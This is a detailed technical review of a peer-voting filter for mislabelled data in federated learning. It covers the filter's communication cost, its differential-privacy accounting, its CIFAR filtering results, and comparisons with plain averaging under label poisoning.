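With N participants, each trial update goes to N − 1 testers, who each return a vote, so participants send N(N − 1) updates and N(N − 1) votes in total. Each tester measures the loss of the warm-up model and of N − 1 trial models, which makes N measurements per tester and N² in total. The table assumes that everyone sends only the last layer of a ten-class model.

| | 100 participants | 1,000 participants |
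|---|---|---|
| Trial updates delivered | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Data received by each participant | 3 MB | 31 MB |
| Data delivered in total | 305 MB | 31 GB |
| Votes | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Loss measurements | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

For 100 participants, all the trial updates together are smaller than one copy of the full network. Sending the full network each time would take about 3.4 terabytes. If a server relays the messages, each contributor uploads its update only once, but the testers still download the same amount.

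Scoring also takes little computation. A contributor trains only once, regardless of the number of testers, and processes 300 examples with three epochs and a batch of 100. The trial models differ only in their last layer, so a tester can run its 50 images through the frozen layers once, store the features, and apply each new last layer to them.

The total number of trial updates still grows with the square of the number of participants. A server could limit this by assigning each batch to a random sample of testers. With 20 testers per batch, 1,000 participants would exchange 20,000 trial updates instead of nearly a million, but the totals would be less reliable because each would include only 20 votes.

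### Screening once or in every round

Screening participants when they join takes the least work. If a newcomer joins a federation of 100, it sends out 100 trial updates and the server receives 100 votes. The 2022 paper suggests this as an option, and participants in the 2025 follow-up also form their groups only once.

The threshold is harder to set when the server screens a single newcomer, because k-means needs several totals to divide into groups. The server can compare the newcomer with earlier participants, but their votes came from trials on an older model. If newer models are harder to improve, the newcomer will score lower than it would have earlier. The server could instead wait for several newcomers and screen them together, or ask existing participants to submit new trials. Checking participants only when they join also misses faults that develop later, such as a broken sensor.

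With 100 participants, screening in every round would add about 3 megabytes to each participant's downloads. This is less than 1% of the download for a full copy of the network, so the extra traffic is a minor obstacle in a federation that already sends full copies. Availability is a bigger obstacle because forming the groups requires scores between all participants, and only 10% of the 100 participants in the 2025 simulations train in an ordinary round. If only ten phones are online, each batch gets nine votes.

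Repeated screening also repeats the threshold's errors. If k-means rejects half of an honest federation each time and exclusion is permanent, about 12 of 100 participants remain after three rounds. Letting excluded participants submit new trials in later rounds would avoid this.

### Why not let the server test the batches?

The server could score the trial updates itself, using the trusted data it already has for the warm-up. This would take N updates and N + 1 loss measurements, while peer scoring takes nearly N² of each. The server has 600 trusted images in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and FLTrust worked well with 100 when they represented the participants' data.

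The server could not use the same images for training and testing, though. The warm-up model has already fitted them, so even an honest batch might raise the loss on them. Setting aside 100 of the 600 images for testing would solve this and only slightly weaken the warm-up. If the server's data match the participants' data, this simpler filter would probably perform about as well as peer voting.

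Scores from other participants are more useful when the server's data do not match the participants' data. In a federation of 100, the other participants score each batch on a total of 4,950 test images, which can include classes or conditions missing from the server's data. FLTrust failed when the server's images were badly skewed, but the other participants' test images need not share that skew.

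*Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning*, an article in ERCIM News, describes EEE, another distributed method that works without a common representative dataset. Its scores came much closer to the participants' Shapley values than the scores from two methods in which participants evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation also gives participants a reason to exaggerate their contributions. Lazy influence avoids this conflict of interest because nobody votes on their own batch.

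However, peer voting does not make full use of the variety in the test data. Suppose a hospital contributes cases of a rare disease, and only five of the 99 testers have such patients. If those five vote for the batch and the other 94 vote against it because it slightly raises their loss, the total is −89. A server with a few rare cases in its own test set could weigh a large improvement on them against the slight harm elsewhere, and might accept the batch.

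## How private are the scores, and what does the privacy cost?

In the lazy influence filter, both the trial updates and the votes depend on private data. Rokvic and colleagues add random noise to both and report that the filter still works at a strict privacy level, ε = 1. The noise on the votes averages out when enough testers take part. The stated privacy level applies to a single vote, but each tester uses the same test set to vote on every other participant.

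### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about an input from a randomised output. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, define it for the value that one user reports. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two values v₁ and v₂ and any set R of possible outputs,

P(A(v₁) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(v₂) is in R)

With ε = 1, any output is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under one value as under another. An observer who thought two values equally likely can be at most 73% sure of either after seeing the output, whatever else the observer knows. There is no agreed safe level of ε, and Erlingsson and colleagues cite values from 0.01 to 10 in the literature.

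In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted server collects the true data and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local form, each participant adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the server. Google, Apple and Microsoft have collected user data this way, according to *Randomize the Future* (2021). Results are less accurate in the local form because every report carries its own noise.

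The guarantee also depends on whether it protects a single record or a participant's whole dataset. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) favours protecting single records when the participants are institutions such as hospitals, because patients already trust their own hospital with their records. Protecting single records is a weaker guarantee than protecting the whole dataset, and it allows a more accurate model.

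### What an update or a vote can reveal

A trial update can reveal which classes a batch contains. The last layer has one constant term per class. In the first training step, the constant for "dog" rises if the share of dogs in the batch exceeds the average probability the model gives to "dog", and falls if it is lower. Anyone who can guess that average can estimate the share of dogs from the size of the change. If the data came from a hospital, the same calculation would estimate the share of patients in the batch with a particular diagnosis.

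Attackers can sometimes reconstruct the examples from an update. They start with random inputs and labels, compute the update these would produce, and adjust them until the computed update matches the real one. Training only the last layer makes this harder, because the update has 7,690 numbers while 100 images have 76,800 features. But an attacker who knows what typical images look like can fill in some of the missing information, so having fewer equations than unknowns does not guarantee privacy, here or in the regression protocol of Richardson and colleagues. The trial update also goes to every other participant, whereas an ordinary update goes only to the server.

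A vote is a single bit, but the server could choose what that bit reveals. For example, it could invent a contributor whose trial model differs from the current one only in a slightly higher constant for "dog". This change lowers a tester's loss if dogs make up a larger share of its test set than the model predicts on average, so the server would learn from the vote whether they do. Further trials with larger changes would narrow down the share.

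Boston University's *Lecture 2* shows that an attacker can reconstruct a list of yes-or-no values with at most 4E mistakes if they learn the number of "yes" values in every possible subset, with an error of at most E each time. With 50 values and an error of 2, the attacker would get at least 42 right. This would take 2^50 answers, so the attack is impractical in this form, but it shows that a small fixed error cannot protect data against unlimited questions.

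### Randomised response on the votes

Survey researchers developed randomised response in the 1960s for sensitive questions. Each respondent secretly flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random, so no single answer is incriminating. The lazy influence filter applies the same idea to a tester's true vote v:

- with probability p/2, report +1
- with probability p/2, report −1
- with probability 1 − p, report v

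Rokvic and colleagues take their privacy formula from RAPPOR, a system that Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser:

ε = 2 ln((1 − p/2) / (p/2))

For ε = 1, the fraction must equal e^½ ≈ 1.65, which gives p ≈ 0.755. A tester then reports its true vote 62% of the time and the opposite 38% of the time. On average, an honest approval adds only 0.245 to the total instead of 1. If n testers vote and a share q of them truly approve,

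expected total = n(1 − p)(2q − 1)

standard deviation = √(n[1 − (1 − p)²])

| Testers | Share who truly approve | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of a total below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 24 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 99 | 70% | 10 | 10 | 16% |
| 499 | 70% | 49 | 22 | 1.2% |

Noise grows with the square root of the number of votes, so five times as many testers make the expected total five times as large but the noise only about 2.2 times as large. Halving ε roughly halves the strength of each vote, so it takes about four times as many testers to compensate. With 70% approval, the expected total is two standard deviations above zero when there are about 390 testers at ε = 1, or about 1,590 at ε = 0.5.

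These numbers are small for local differential privacy. When Erlingsson and colleagues simulated a similar level of noise, 10,000 reports were too few to show the shape of a bell curve, and a close match took a million. The filter needs fewer reports because it only has to determine whether each batch falls above or below a threshold.

Rokvic and colleagues write that the summed votes match the true value in expectation, but they match only after being divided by 1 − p. The division makes no difference to a k-means threshold if everyone uses the same p. However, Rokvic and colleagues also let participants choose their own p, and the votes of a tester who chooses ε = 0.5 count only half as much as those of one who chooses ε = 1. Gascón, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that local noise also gives dishonest reporters extra leverage.

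### The formula overstates the loss from one vote

A report of +1 has probability 1 − p/2 if the true vote is +1, and p/2 if it is −1. At p = 0.755, the ratio of these probabilities is 1.65, or e^0.5, so a single vote has a privacy loss (ε) of 0.5, half the stated value. Erlingsson and colleagues use this standard bound for a single yes-or-no question. With p = 0.5, they get ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, whereas the formula in the lazy influence paper would give 2.2.

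The factor of two comes from how RAPPOR encodes values as strings of bits. Each string has up to h bits set to 1, so two strings can differ in as many as 2h bits. This gives a factor of 2h, which is 2 when h is 1. A vote needs only one bit, so the factor of two is unnecessary.

The filter therefore adds more noise than its privacy guarantee for a single vote requires. Setting p ≈ 0.538 would be enough for an actual ε of 1, and would raise the strength of an honest vote to 0.462. With 99 testers and 70% approval, the expected total would rise from 10 to 18, and the chance that it falls below zero would drop from 16% to about 2%.

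### One test set, many votes

Privacy losses add up when someone answers several questions about the same data. A tester in a federation of 100 votes on 99 batches, so with independent noise on each vote, the privacy bound for its test set is ε = 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. Since e^49.5 is more than 10^21, this bound gives no meaningful protection. To keep the total at ε = 1, each vote's ε would have to be about 0.01. Even if all 99 testers approved of a batch, its expected vote total would then be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 10.

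This is a worst case, in which replacing the test set reverses all 99 votes. Replacing one of its 50 images would change only the close votes, so the votes probably reveal much less about any one image. But guaranteeing this would require proving how many votes a single image can change.

Contributors are better off in this respect because each one sends the same noisy update to everyone, so 99 testers who pool their copies learn no more from them than from a single copy. A contributor's privacy loss grows only when it submits another trial.

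Privacy also weakens if a tester votes repeatedly on the same question with new noise each time. In 100 votes, the tester would typically report the truth 62 times and the opposite 38 times. An observer who initially thought both answers equally likely would then have odds of about 160,000 to 1 on the right one. RAPPOR prevents this by storing the first noisy answer and reusing it, so further reports add no privacy loss.

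Rokvic and colleagues adopt this rule and have testers reuse the noisy answer "for all future reports on this distinct value". But a vote has only two values. If a tester draws one noisy answer for "approve" and one for "reject" and uses them for every contributor, there are four possibilities at ε = 1:

| Stored answer for "approve" | Stored answer for "reject" | Probability | Reported votes |
|---|---|---|---|
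| +1 | −1 | 39% | All true |
| −1 | +1 | 14% | All reversed |
| +1 | +1 | 23.5% | All +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 23.5% | All −1 |

In the first two cases, which together have a probability of 53%, the server sees exactly which batches the tester judged alike. If most batches are clean, the server can usually guess which group the tester approved. A test set that divided the batches differently could never have produced the same mixed pattern of votes, so no finite ε holds for the votes as a whole. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that reuse gives full protection only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. A tester's votes on different batches are correlated because they all depend on one test set.

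Storing a separate answer for each contributor avoids the pattern in the table, though the privacy losses across contributors still add up. Asking again about the same trial then reveals nothing more, but it doesn't help the filter either, because the noise is the same every time and an honest participant with an unlucky total keeps that total. If the contributor submits a new trial on a later model, the true vote may have changed, and a change in the reported vote would reveal that.

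RAPPOR also adds new noise to the stored answer each time a user reports, so that an observer can't use a long stored answer to track the user. The lazy influence filter uses the stored answer without new noise, which matters little if the server already knows who sent each vote.

### Noise on the trial update

A contributor protects its batch by shortening its gradient if it is longer than a clipping threshold, then adding Gaussian noise. Clipping limits the sensitivity, which is the most the result can change when the protected data change. Without this limit, no fixed amount of noise would be enough to protect the batch.

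Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition with ε alone, as *A Tail of Two Densities* (2019) explains. If two bell curves have different centres, the ratio between them grows without limit far out in the tails. The usual remedy is to add a small allowance δ:

P(A(v₁) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(v₂) is in R) + δ

*Differential Privacy*, in the documentation for the federated learning framework Flower, gives the noise needed on a local update as σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.8 times the sensitivity. Rokvic and colleagues report their results with one ε for both the updates and the votes, and no δ. An ε alone is enough for the votes, but a guarantee for Gaussian noise on the updates also needs δ.

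In the bus example, the amount of noise needed depends on whether the guarantee protects a whole batch or a single ride. The trial on the correct batch raised the prediction by 4.5 minutes, from 16 to 20.5. If the contributor limits the change to 5 minutes in either direction, replacing the whole batch could change the result by up to 10 minutes, so σ would be 48 minutes and the trial would be useless. If the guarantee covers only one of the 100 rides, the contributor can limit each ride's effect to 5 minutes in either direction and average the effects. Replacing one ride then changes the result by at most 0.1 minutes, and σ is about half a minute.

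By the same calculation, protecting a whole batch at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in the image model, which has 7,690 parameters, would require a noise vector about 850 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. The filter could hardly have worked with that much noise, so the reported ε for updates more plausibly refers to single records than to whole batches.

Adding testers does not average out this noise, because they all test the same noisy model. The noise also makes every batch look worse on average, because the loss is convex in the last layer's parameters and random changes to them tend to raise it. The k-means threshold can adjust to a general fall in the totals, but only if clean and corrupted batches remain far enough apart. Training only the last layer also helps, because with the same noise strength per parameter, the noise vector for the full network would be about 105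 times as long.

### Measured effects on filtering

Rokvic and colleagues tested the filter in a single round with 30% of the batches corrupted. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, 100 participants and ε = 1, it had 97% recall and 92% precision. The vote calculation gives similar error rates if 87% of testers approve of a clean batch and 13% approve of a corrupted one. Without noise, the totals would then average about +73 for clean batches and −73 for corrupted ones. That gap is large enough that random noise probably caused most of the mistakes.

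Privacy harmed filtering less when there were more participants. With non-IID data and ε = 1, precision rose from 69% with 100 participants to 85% with 500. Rokvic and colleagues also report good filtering with 500 participants at ε = 0.75.

Vote noise doesn't seem to explain all the filter's mistakes on non-IID data. With 100 participants, the filter rejected about 18% of the honest ones. If vote noise alone caused this, the share should fall to about 2% with 500 participants. But the 85% precision with 500 participants implies a share of 7–8%, assuming that 30% were corrupted and the filter caught nearly all of them. The additional rejections may come from differences between participants' data, which extra votes do not remove.

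### Secure aggregation and secure computation

Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the participants' messages, rules out server-side scoring methods such as FLTrust. Lazy influence is partly compatible with secure aggregation because its trial updates are separate from the updates used for training. A federation could hide the training updates from the server while testers see and score the trial updates.

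Secure aggregation suits the votes because the server needs only their total, and it would let the testers add much less noise. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, needs no δ, and *A Tail of Two Densities* proves that a scale of sensitivity/ε is enough. One vote can change the total by at most 2, so ε = 0.5, the actual loss from one randomised vote in the filter, requires a scale of 4, which gives a standard deviation of 5.7. With 99 testers and 70% approval, the total would be about 40 ± 6, compared with 10 ± 10 for randomised votes. Each tester could add a share of the noise so that nobody sees the exact total. The privacy losses from voting on 99 batches would still add up.

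A very large electorate might need no noise at all. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives the example of a referendum in which no realistic attacker knows more than 99% of the votes. The remaining 1%, or 100,000 votes, leaves enough uncertainty to hide any one of them. With 99 testers, an attacker who knows 98 votes can work out the last from the exact total, and a unanimous total reveals every vote. In the experiments in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024), differentially private methods also balanced privacy and usefulness at least as well as more heuristic ones, which is a practical reason to add noise.

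Some methods score participants even when secure aggregation hides their training updates. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines two of them, QI and FedGT. QI evaluates contributions, but it depends on the random selection of participants in each round, which makes it too inaccurate for detecting misbehaviour. FedGT detects misbehaviour but doesn't measure contributions. The combination performed better than either method alone.

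Secure multiparty computation could hide the trial updates as well. It lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs and reveal only the result, so a tester could vote on a model without seeing it. Applying the last layer to 50 test images takes 384,000 multiplications, or about 3.8 billion for all 9,900 pairs in a federation of 100. Each multiplication takes far more computation under encryption than in ordinary code, and the loss also requires logarithms and exponentials, which are even harder to compute securely. Contributors could then stop adding noise to trial updates, where adding testers does not average it out. The votes would still need noise, because secure computation does not limit what the totals reveal.

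## How well do the scores separate corrupted batches from clean and from unusual ones?

With 100 participants, the lazy influence filter caught between 92% and 99% of heavily mislabelled batches in each of four settings. The share of honest participants it wrongly rejected varied far more, from about 1% in the best setting to 32% in the worst, where participants held different classes of images.

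### Results with 100 participants

Rokvic and colleagues ran one round of federated learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a Vision Transformer. Each participant had 100 training images and 50 test images. In 30 of the 100 batches, they gave random labels to 90% of the images. They also added privacy noise to the trial updates and votes, at a stated ε of 1. The percentages are averages over eight runs, given with standard deviations, and the counts are calculated from the percentages.

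| Data | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Corrupted batches rejected, of 30 | Honest batches rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 97.1 ± 3.5 | 91.9 ± 7.2 | 29 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 93.8 ± 5.1 | 69.0 ± 6.3 | 28 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 99.2 ± 2.2 | 98.0 ± 2.3 | 30 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 92.5 ± 5.7 | 55.4 ± 3.9 | 28 | 22 |

In the last row, the filter rejects half of the participants, and 22 of the 50 it rejects are honest. It judges 75% of all batches correctly, while a server that accepted every batch would be right about 70% of the time. The filter also cuts the share of corrupted batches among those accepted from 30% to about 4.5%, a benefit not reflected in that comparison, but it keeps only 48 of the 70 honest batches.

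On non-IID data, precision falls by much more than it varies between runs. The small fall in recall on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance.

With IID data, the filter did slightly better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 is the harder task. Two differences probably helped. A random label is correct one time in ten on CIFAR-10 but only one time in a hundred on CIFAR-100, so the corrupted batches contained even less useful information. The server's warm-up data also had only about six images for each of the 100 classes, so the model had more left to learn from clean batches.

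Rokvic and colleagues did not compare peer voting with another defence on the same task, such as a server that scores the trial updates on its own trusted images. The table therefore shows that the votes carry information about label errors, but not whether peer voting finds more of them than a simpler method would.

### Why testers reject honest batches

A tester votes on whether a batch helps with the tester's own data. Two honest participants whose data cover different classes can therefore vote against each other's batches.

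Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues give a useful way to see this in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025). If a participant has enough examples of each class, the gradient on its data is roughly a weighted average of one gradient per class:

g_A ≈ Σ p_A(c) μ(c)

Here p_A(c) is the share of class c in A's data, and μ(c) is the average gradient on all examples of that class. The test gradient of tester B has the same form with B's shares. The first-order influence of A's batch on B's test loss is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients:

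g_A·g_B ≈ Σ p_A(c) p_B(d) μ(c)·μ(d), summed over all pairs of classes c and d

Pairs of the same class (c = d) contribute positive terms, while pairs of different classes often contribute negative ones, because training a model to predict "dog" makes it less likely to predict any other class.

We can estimate the size of these terms from the last layer of a classifier. Suppose the model starts by giving all K classes the same probability. If two images have features with dot product s, their gradients have dot product (1 − 1/K)s when the labels agree and −s/K when they differ. Suppose also that K is 10, and that s is 1 for images of the same class and 0.5 for images of different classes. The average dot product between gradients from A and B is then 0.9m − 0.05(1 − m), where m is the chance that a random image from A and a random image from B share a class.

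| Contributor's batch | Tester's images | First-order score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | All ten classes | +0.045 |
| Dogs and cats | Cats and horses | +0.19 |
| Dogs and cats | Ships and trucks | −0.05 |
| All ten classes, random labels | Any | 0 |

The tester with ships and trucks scores the correctly labelled dogs and cats lower than a batch of random labels. The gradients from random labels mostly cancel out, whereas the dogs and cats consistently push the model towards two labels that are wrong for all of this tester's images. Using a warm-up model that already recognises most images changes the scores, because random labels then do more harm and each correctly labelled image produces a smaller gradient. But the dogs and cats still push the model towards labels this tester never needs.

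With these numbers, a tester approves of an honest batch only if m is above about 5%. If every participant held a single class out of ten, nine in ten testers would oppose each honest batch. The skew in the experiment was strong but left more overlap than this. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so two participants with a few classes each are less likely to share one. That may be why the filter rejected 32% of honest participants on CIFAR-100, compared with 18% on CIFAR-10.

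Defences that look for outliers among the updates have the same difficulty. Erbani and colleagues address it by having each participant weight its examples so that its gradient looks as if its classes followed a common target distribution. They report that this significantly outperforms earlier robust methods on data with skewed labels. A contributor could weight its trial update in the same way. However, weighting cannot supply a class that the contributor lacks, and the participants may have to tell the server their class proportions to agree on a target. The method also assumes that images of one class look alike across participants, so it would not help a hospital whose scanner differs from the others.

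### More testers

With 500 participants, precision on non-IID CIFAR-10 rose from 69% to 85%. If 30% of the batches were again corrupted and the filter caught nearly all of them, it rejected about 26 of the 350 honest participants, or 7%, down from 18%.

Rokvic and colleagues explain that more testers provide more samples of the different distributions, so honest participants get over the threshold. This explanation is incomplete because the share of testers who approve of a batch stays about the same as the federation grows. If 5% of participants have pictures of a rare class, for example, there are five of them in a federation of 100 and 25 in a federation of 500. With more testers, the total becomes a more reliable measure of the share who approve. This makes an honest batch more likely to pass if its true support is just above the threshold, but more likely to fail if its support is below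 it.

### The same score as a measure of similarity

The score depends on who is testing, and Rokvic and colleagues use this in their 2025 follow-up. Their method, pFedLIA, groups participants whose data help one another and trains a separate model for each group. A low score there means that two participants should not share a model, and nobody has to be excluded from training.

The image experiments used 100 participants and ResNet-18. In the simplest setting, the classes were split among five groups with no overlap, so each group had two classes of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, or 20 of CIFAR-100. The participants trained one shared model for 20 rounds, formed groups once using the scores, and then averaged their models only within groups. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four runs.

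| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 24.4 | 61.0 | 48.2 |
| Everybody trains alone | 72.8 | 84.7 | 34.4 |
| Best competing method | 81.0 | 98.6 | 51.2 |
| Groups formed by score | 86.1 | 99.1 | 68.1 |
| Correct groups, known in advance | 86.1 | 99.1 | 68.3 |

The scores recovered the groups almost perfectly. The best evidence is the comparison with the correct groups, where the difference is at most 0.2 points. The gain over the shared model is weaker evidence because part of it comes from an easier task. A model for a group with two classes only has to tell those two apart.

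The results were less consistent when the groups overlapped, with each participant also having a 50% chance of receiving classes from outside its group. Grouping by score then gave 74.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.0% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100 it gave 57.1% against 40.1%, but with a standard deviation of 13 points over the four runs. On Fashion-MNIST it did worse than two competing methods.

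Rokvic and colleagues also tested the method on real Norwegian, Swedish and Danish text from OSCAR, a web collection. The participants trained GPT-2 to predict the next word. Without being given the number of languages, the method formed three groups that roughly matched the languages. Training within these groups reached a loss comparable to a single model trained centrally on all the text, while federated averaging across all participants failed to learn.

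The central model learned from all three languages together, so Danish text did not spoil the training data for Norwegian speakers, even though the scores separated the two. A filter that relied on the same scores could have rejected the Danish text. Suppose a federation has 60 Norwegian, 30 Swedish and 10 Danish participants, and every tester approves only of batches in its own language. Without privacy noise, the totals would be +19 for Norwegian batches, −41 for Swedish and −81 for Danish. K-means would put the Swedish and Danish batches in the lower group, and the server would reject 40 honest participants. Real testers would disagree less sharply, since the three languages have much in common.

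A server that groups participants still needs a filter. A participant with random labels would have to go into some group or be left on its own, and the follow-up experiments did not include corrupted labels. In the thesis, Rokvic treats the two uses as complementary, with influence scores to find bad data and clustering to handle honest differences. A server could combine them by forming groups first and then letting the members of each group vote on one another's batches. Small groups would provide few votes, which is a serious drawback when each vote includes privacy noise.

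### What the loss of an honest batch costs

Rokvic and colleagues prioritise recall over precision. They also present some rejections of honest data as a benefit, because the score can identify correctly labelled data that contribute little to the model.

However, excluding participants with unusual data can make the model less accurate. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) simulated 100 participants with digits or CIFAR-10 images. In one test, they gave 90 participants all ten classes and the other ten only two, four or seven. The server either chose participants at random in each round or never chose the unusual ten. Excluding those ten significantly lowered the final model's accuracy, although training converged in fewer rounds. Accuracy fell further when the excluded participants had more classes.

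In the other test, 80% of the participants had mislabelled data. For example, everything in class 1 was labelled 2, everything in class 2 was labelled 3, and so on for three or five classes. Excluding these participants raised accuracy substantially, whereas excluding participants merely because their data are skewed does damage, even when they make up only a tenth of the federation.

Tsai and colleagues then tested whether a score based on test data could distinguish wrong labels from a small number of classes. After local training, their server measures each model's accuracy on its own test set and rescales the results so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The score fell as the proportion of wrong labels rose, but it also usually fell as the number of classes in a correctly labelled dataset went down. A low score can therefore mean either wrong labels or few classes, which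 they name as a limitation of their method. When scores vary widely, their selection rule favours high scores, which they acknowledge may be the wrong choice if skew is the main cause of the variation.

The size of a dataset can also affect its score. On CIFAR-10 with 500 images per participant, scores dropped for some participants with many classes because they had too few images of each. The drop disappeared with 1,000 images per participant. In the lazy influence experiment, IID batches of 100 CIFAR-100 images passed easily even though they contained on average only one image of each class. This is probably because participants trained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

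Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a small group of patients. Suppose 2% of the scans in a test set show a rare disease, and the filter rejects every hospital that treats it. If the model would have recognised 80% of these cases and now recognises none, overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, and removing mislabelled batches elsewhere could easily raise it by more than that. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes a similar pattern outside federated learning. Chest X-ray models that improved overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A test of a filter should therefore report accuracy for each class or patient group, along with recall and precision.

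### How much harm must corrupted batches do?

Filtering pays if the harm it prevents exceeds the value of the honest data it discards. As a rough approximation, assume that the effects of batches add up, that every corrupted batch does the same harm, and that every honest batch brings the same benefit. The filter is then worth using if

harm of a corrupted batch / benefit of an honest batch > honest batches rejected / corrupted batches rejected

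The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. For non-IID CIFAR-100 it is 22.3/27.8, or 0.8, so under these assumptions the filter is worth using if a corrupted batch does at least 80% as much harm as an honest batch does good. The ratio rises quickly as corruption becomes rarer, because there are more honest participants to reject and fewer corrupted ones to catch. The ratios in the table hold only if the filter keeps the error rates it had with 30% corruption.

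| Corrupted participants | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 19 | 34 |

These figures probably overstate the filter's performance when corruption is rare, because k-means may then split the honest batches and reject more of them. But losing one honest batch does little harm when many others contain the same kind of data, so a high ratio is easier to reach with IID data.

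Whether filtering is worthwhile at 5–10% corruption therefore depends on how much damage a few bad participants can do, and the published results conflict on this point.

### Does 5–10% corruption ruin a model?

Rokvic and colleagues motivate their filter with a digit experiment in which 5–10% corruption made the model practically unusable. A perfect filter that knew the corrupted participants in advance restored the model's performance. The figure caption describes the unfiltered model as centrally trained and the filtered one as federated, but the text discusses both as federated learning. If the caption is right, the two curves differ in training method as well as filtering.

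The effect is surprisingly large. If 10% of the participants have entirely random labels and everyone has the same amount of data, about 9% of all labels are wrong. Each digit then has its correct label about 91% of the time and each wrong label about 1% of the time. A model that fits these proportions would still assign the correct digit the highest probability. Another training setting, such as the length or learning rate, may have made the model so sensitive to wrong labels, but the paper does not give these settings for the digit experiment.

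Peng, Li and Ling tested the same proportion of corruption with plain averaging in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*. One of their ten participants changed each label b to 9 − b, or to the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. They trained a linear classifier and a small network on digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With IID data, all three models stayed close to the accuracy that plain averaging reached without an attack. These wrong labels are systematic, so they should be at least as harmful as random ones.

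Other experiments also suggest that plain averaging degrades gradually. In the FLTrust experiments, its error rate rose by five points when 20% of participants flipped their labels. The cases of collapse involved more corruption. Plain averaging's accuracy on digits fell to 36.7% when five of ten participants flipped their labels, and in the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, learning failed when seven of the ten classes carried the next class's label.

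These results suggest that wrong labels from 5–10% of participants would not normally ruin a federated model. This conclusion does not extend to falsified updates, because a single participant can send values of any size.

### When plain averaging beats a defence

Peng and colleagues also explain why wrong labels do limited harm. If a share δ of participants is corrupted and their gradients are at most a distance A from the average honest gradient, plain averaging misses that average by at most δA, because the corrupted gradients have a total weight of δ. With wrong labels, A is limited because the participant still computes its gradient on real images by the normal procedure.

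The error of a robust rule, such as one that trims extreme values, can instead be as large as ρξ, where ξ is the greatest distance between one honest gradient and the honest average, and ρ is a constant for the rule. For any rule, ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. When participants have very different data, honest gradients lie about as far from the average as corrupted ones, so ξ is close to A. With 20% corruption, the bound for plain averaging is 0.2A, while the bound for a robust rule is at least 0.33A.

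The experiments supported this analysis. When each of the ten participants held a single class, plain averaging did better than the four defences, although every method fell short of the accuracy without an attack. That shortfall is hard to avoid, because the corrupted participant held the only examples of its class. A finer comparison on digits varied the skew from mild to extreme and the share of labels the corrupted participant flipped from 0% to 100%. Plain averaging was best at every flip rate when α = 0.001, and at every rate except 100% when α = 0.1.

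None of the four defences scores updates on test data, so the results do not apply directly to lazy influence. But a similar calculation shows how much rejecting honest participants can distort the average. If a filter rejects a share φ of them, the average gradient of the remaining honest participants can move by up to φξ/(1 − φ). For non-IID CIFAR-100, φ is 0.32, so the limit is 0.47ξ. The corrupted batches that get through can add a little more, for a total of about 0.49A if ξ equals A, compared with at most 0.3A from 30% corruption without a filter. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the limit with the filter is about 0.25A, slightly better than without one.

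These are worst cases, which assume that the rejected participants' updates all point in the same direction and are as large as possible. The actual shift is probably much smaller, as it is for plain averaging with random labels. Still, on strongly skewed data, a filter with these error rates could do more harm than the mislabelled batches it removes. An operator who suspects only label errors, and expects few of them, has good reason to try plain averaging first.

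### Milder corruption and longer training

Every corrupted batch in the lazy influence experiment had 90% of its labels randomised, which made it almost worthless. Real mistakes are often less extreme. If 30% of a CIFAR-10 batch has random labels, 73% of its labels are still correct. By the first-order calculation above, the batch keeps about 70% of the score it would have with clean labels, so most testers might still approve it.

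Accepting a batch with moderate label noise may be the right decision, since the batch can help more than it harms. But the filter accepts or rejects whole batches, so the wrong labels in an accepted batch remain. If most participants have moderate label noise, rejecting the worst few batches improves little, and a method that selects individual examples would suit the problem better. The recall figures of 92–99% are for severe corruption and don't show how the filter would handle moderate noise.

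The experiment also stops after one round and measures decisions about batches. The only accuracy curve with filtering assumes a perfect filter. Rokvic and colleagues therefore do not show whether a CIFAR-100 model trained on the 50 accepted batches would be more accurate than one trained on all 100. A longer run could also change the decisions, since a class that most testers lack may become more or less useful as the model improves.

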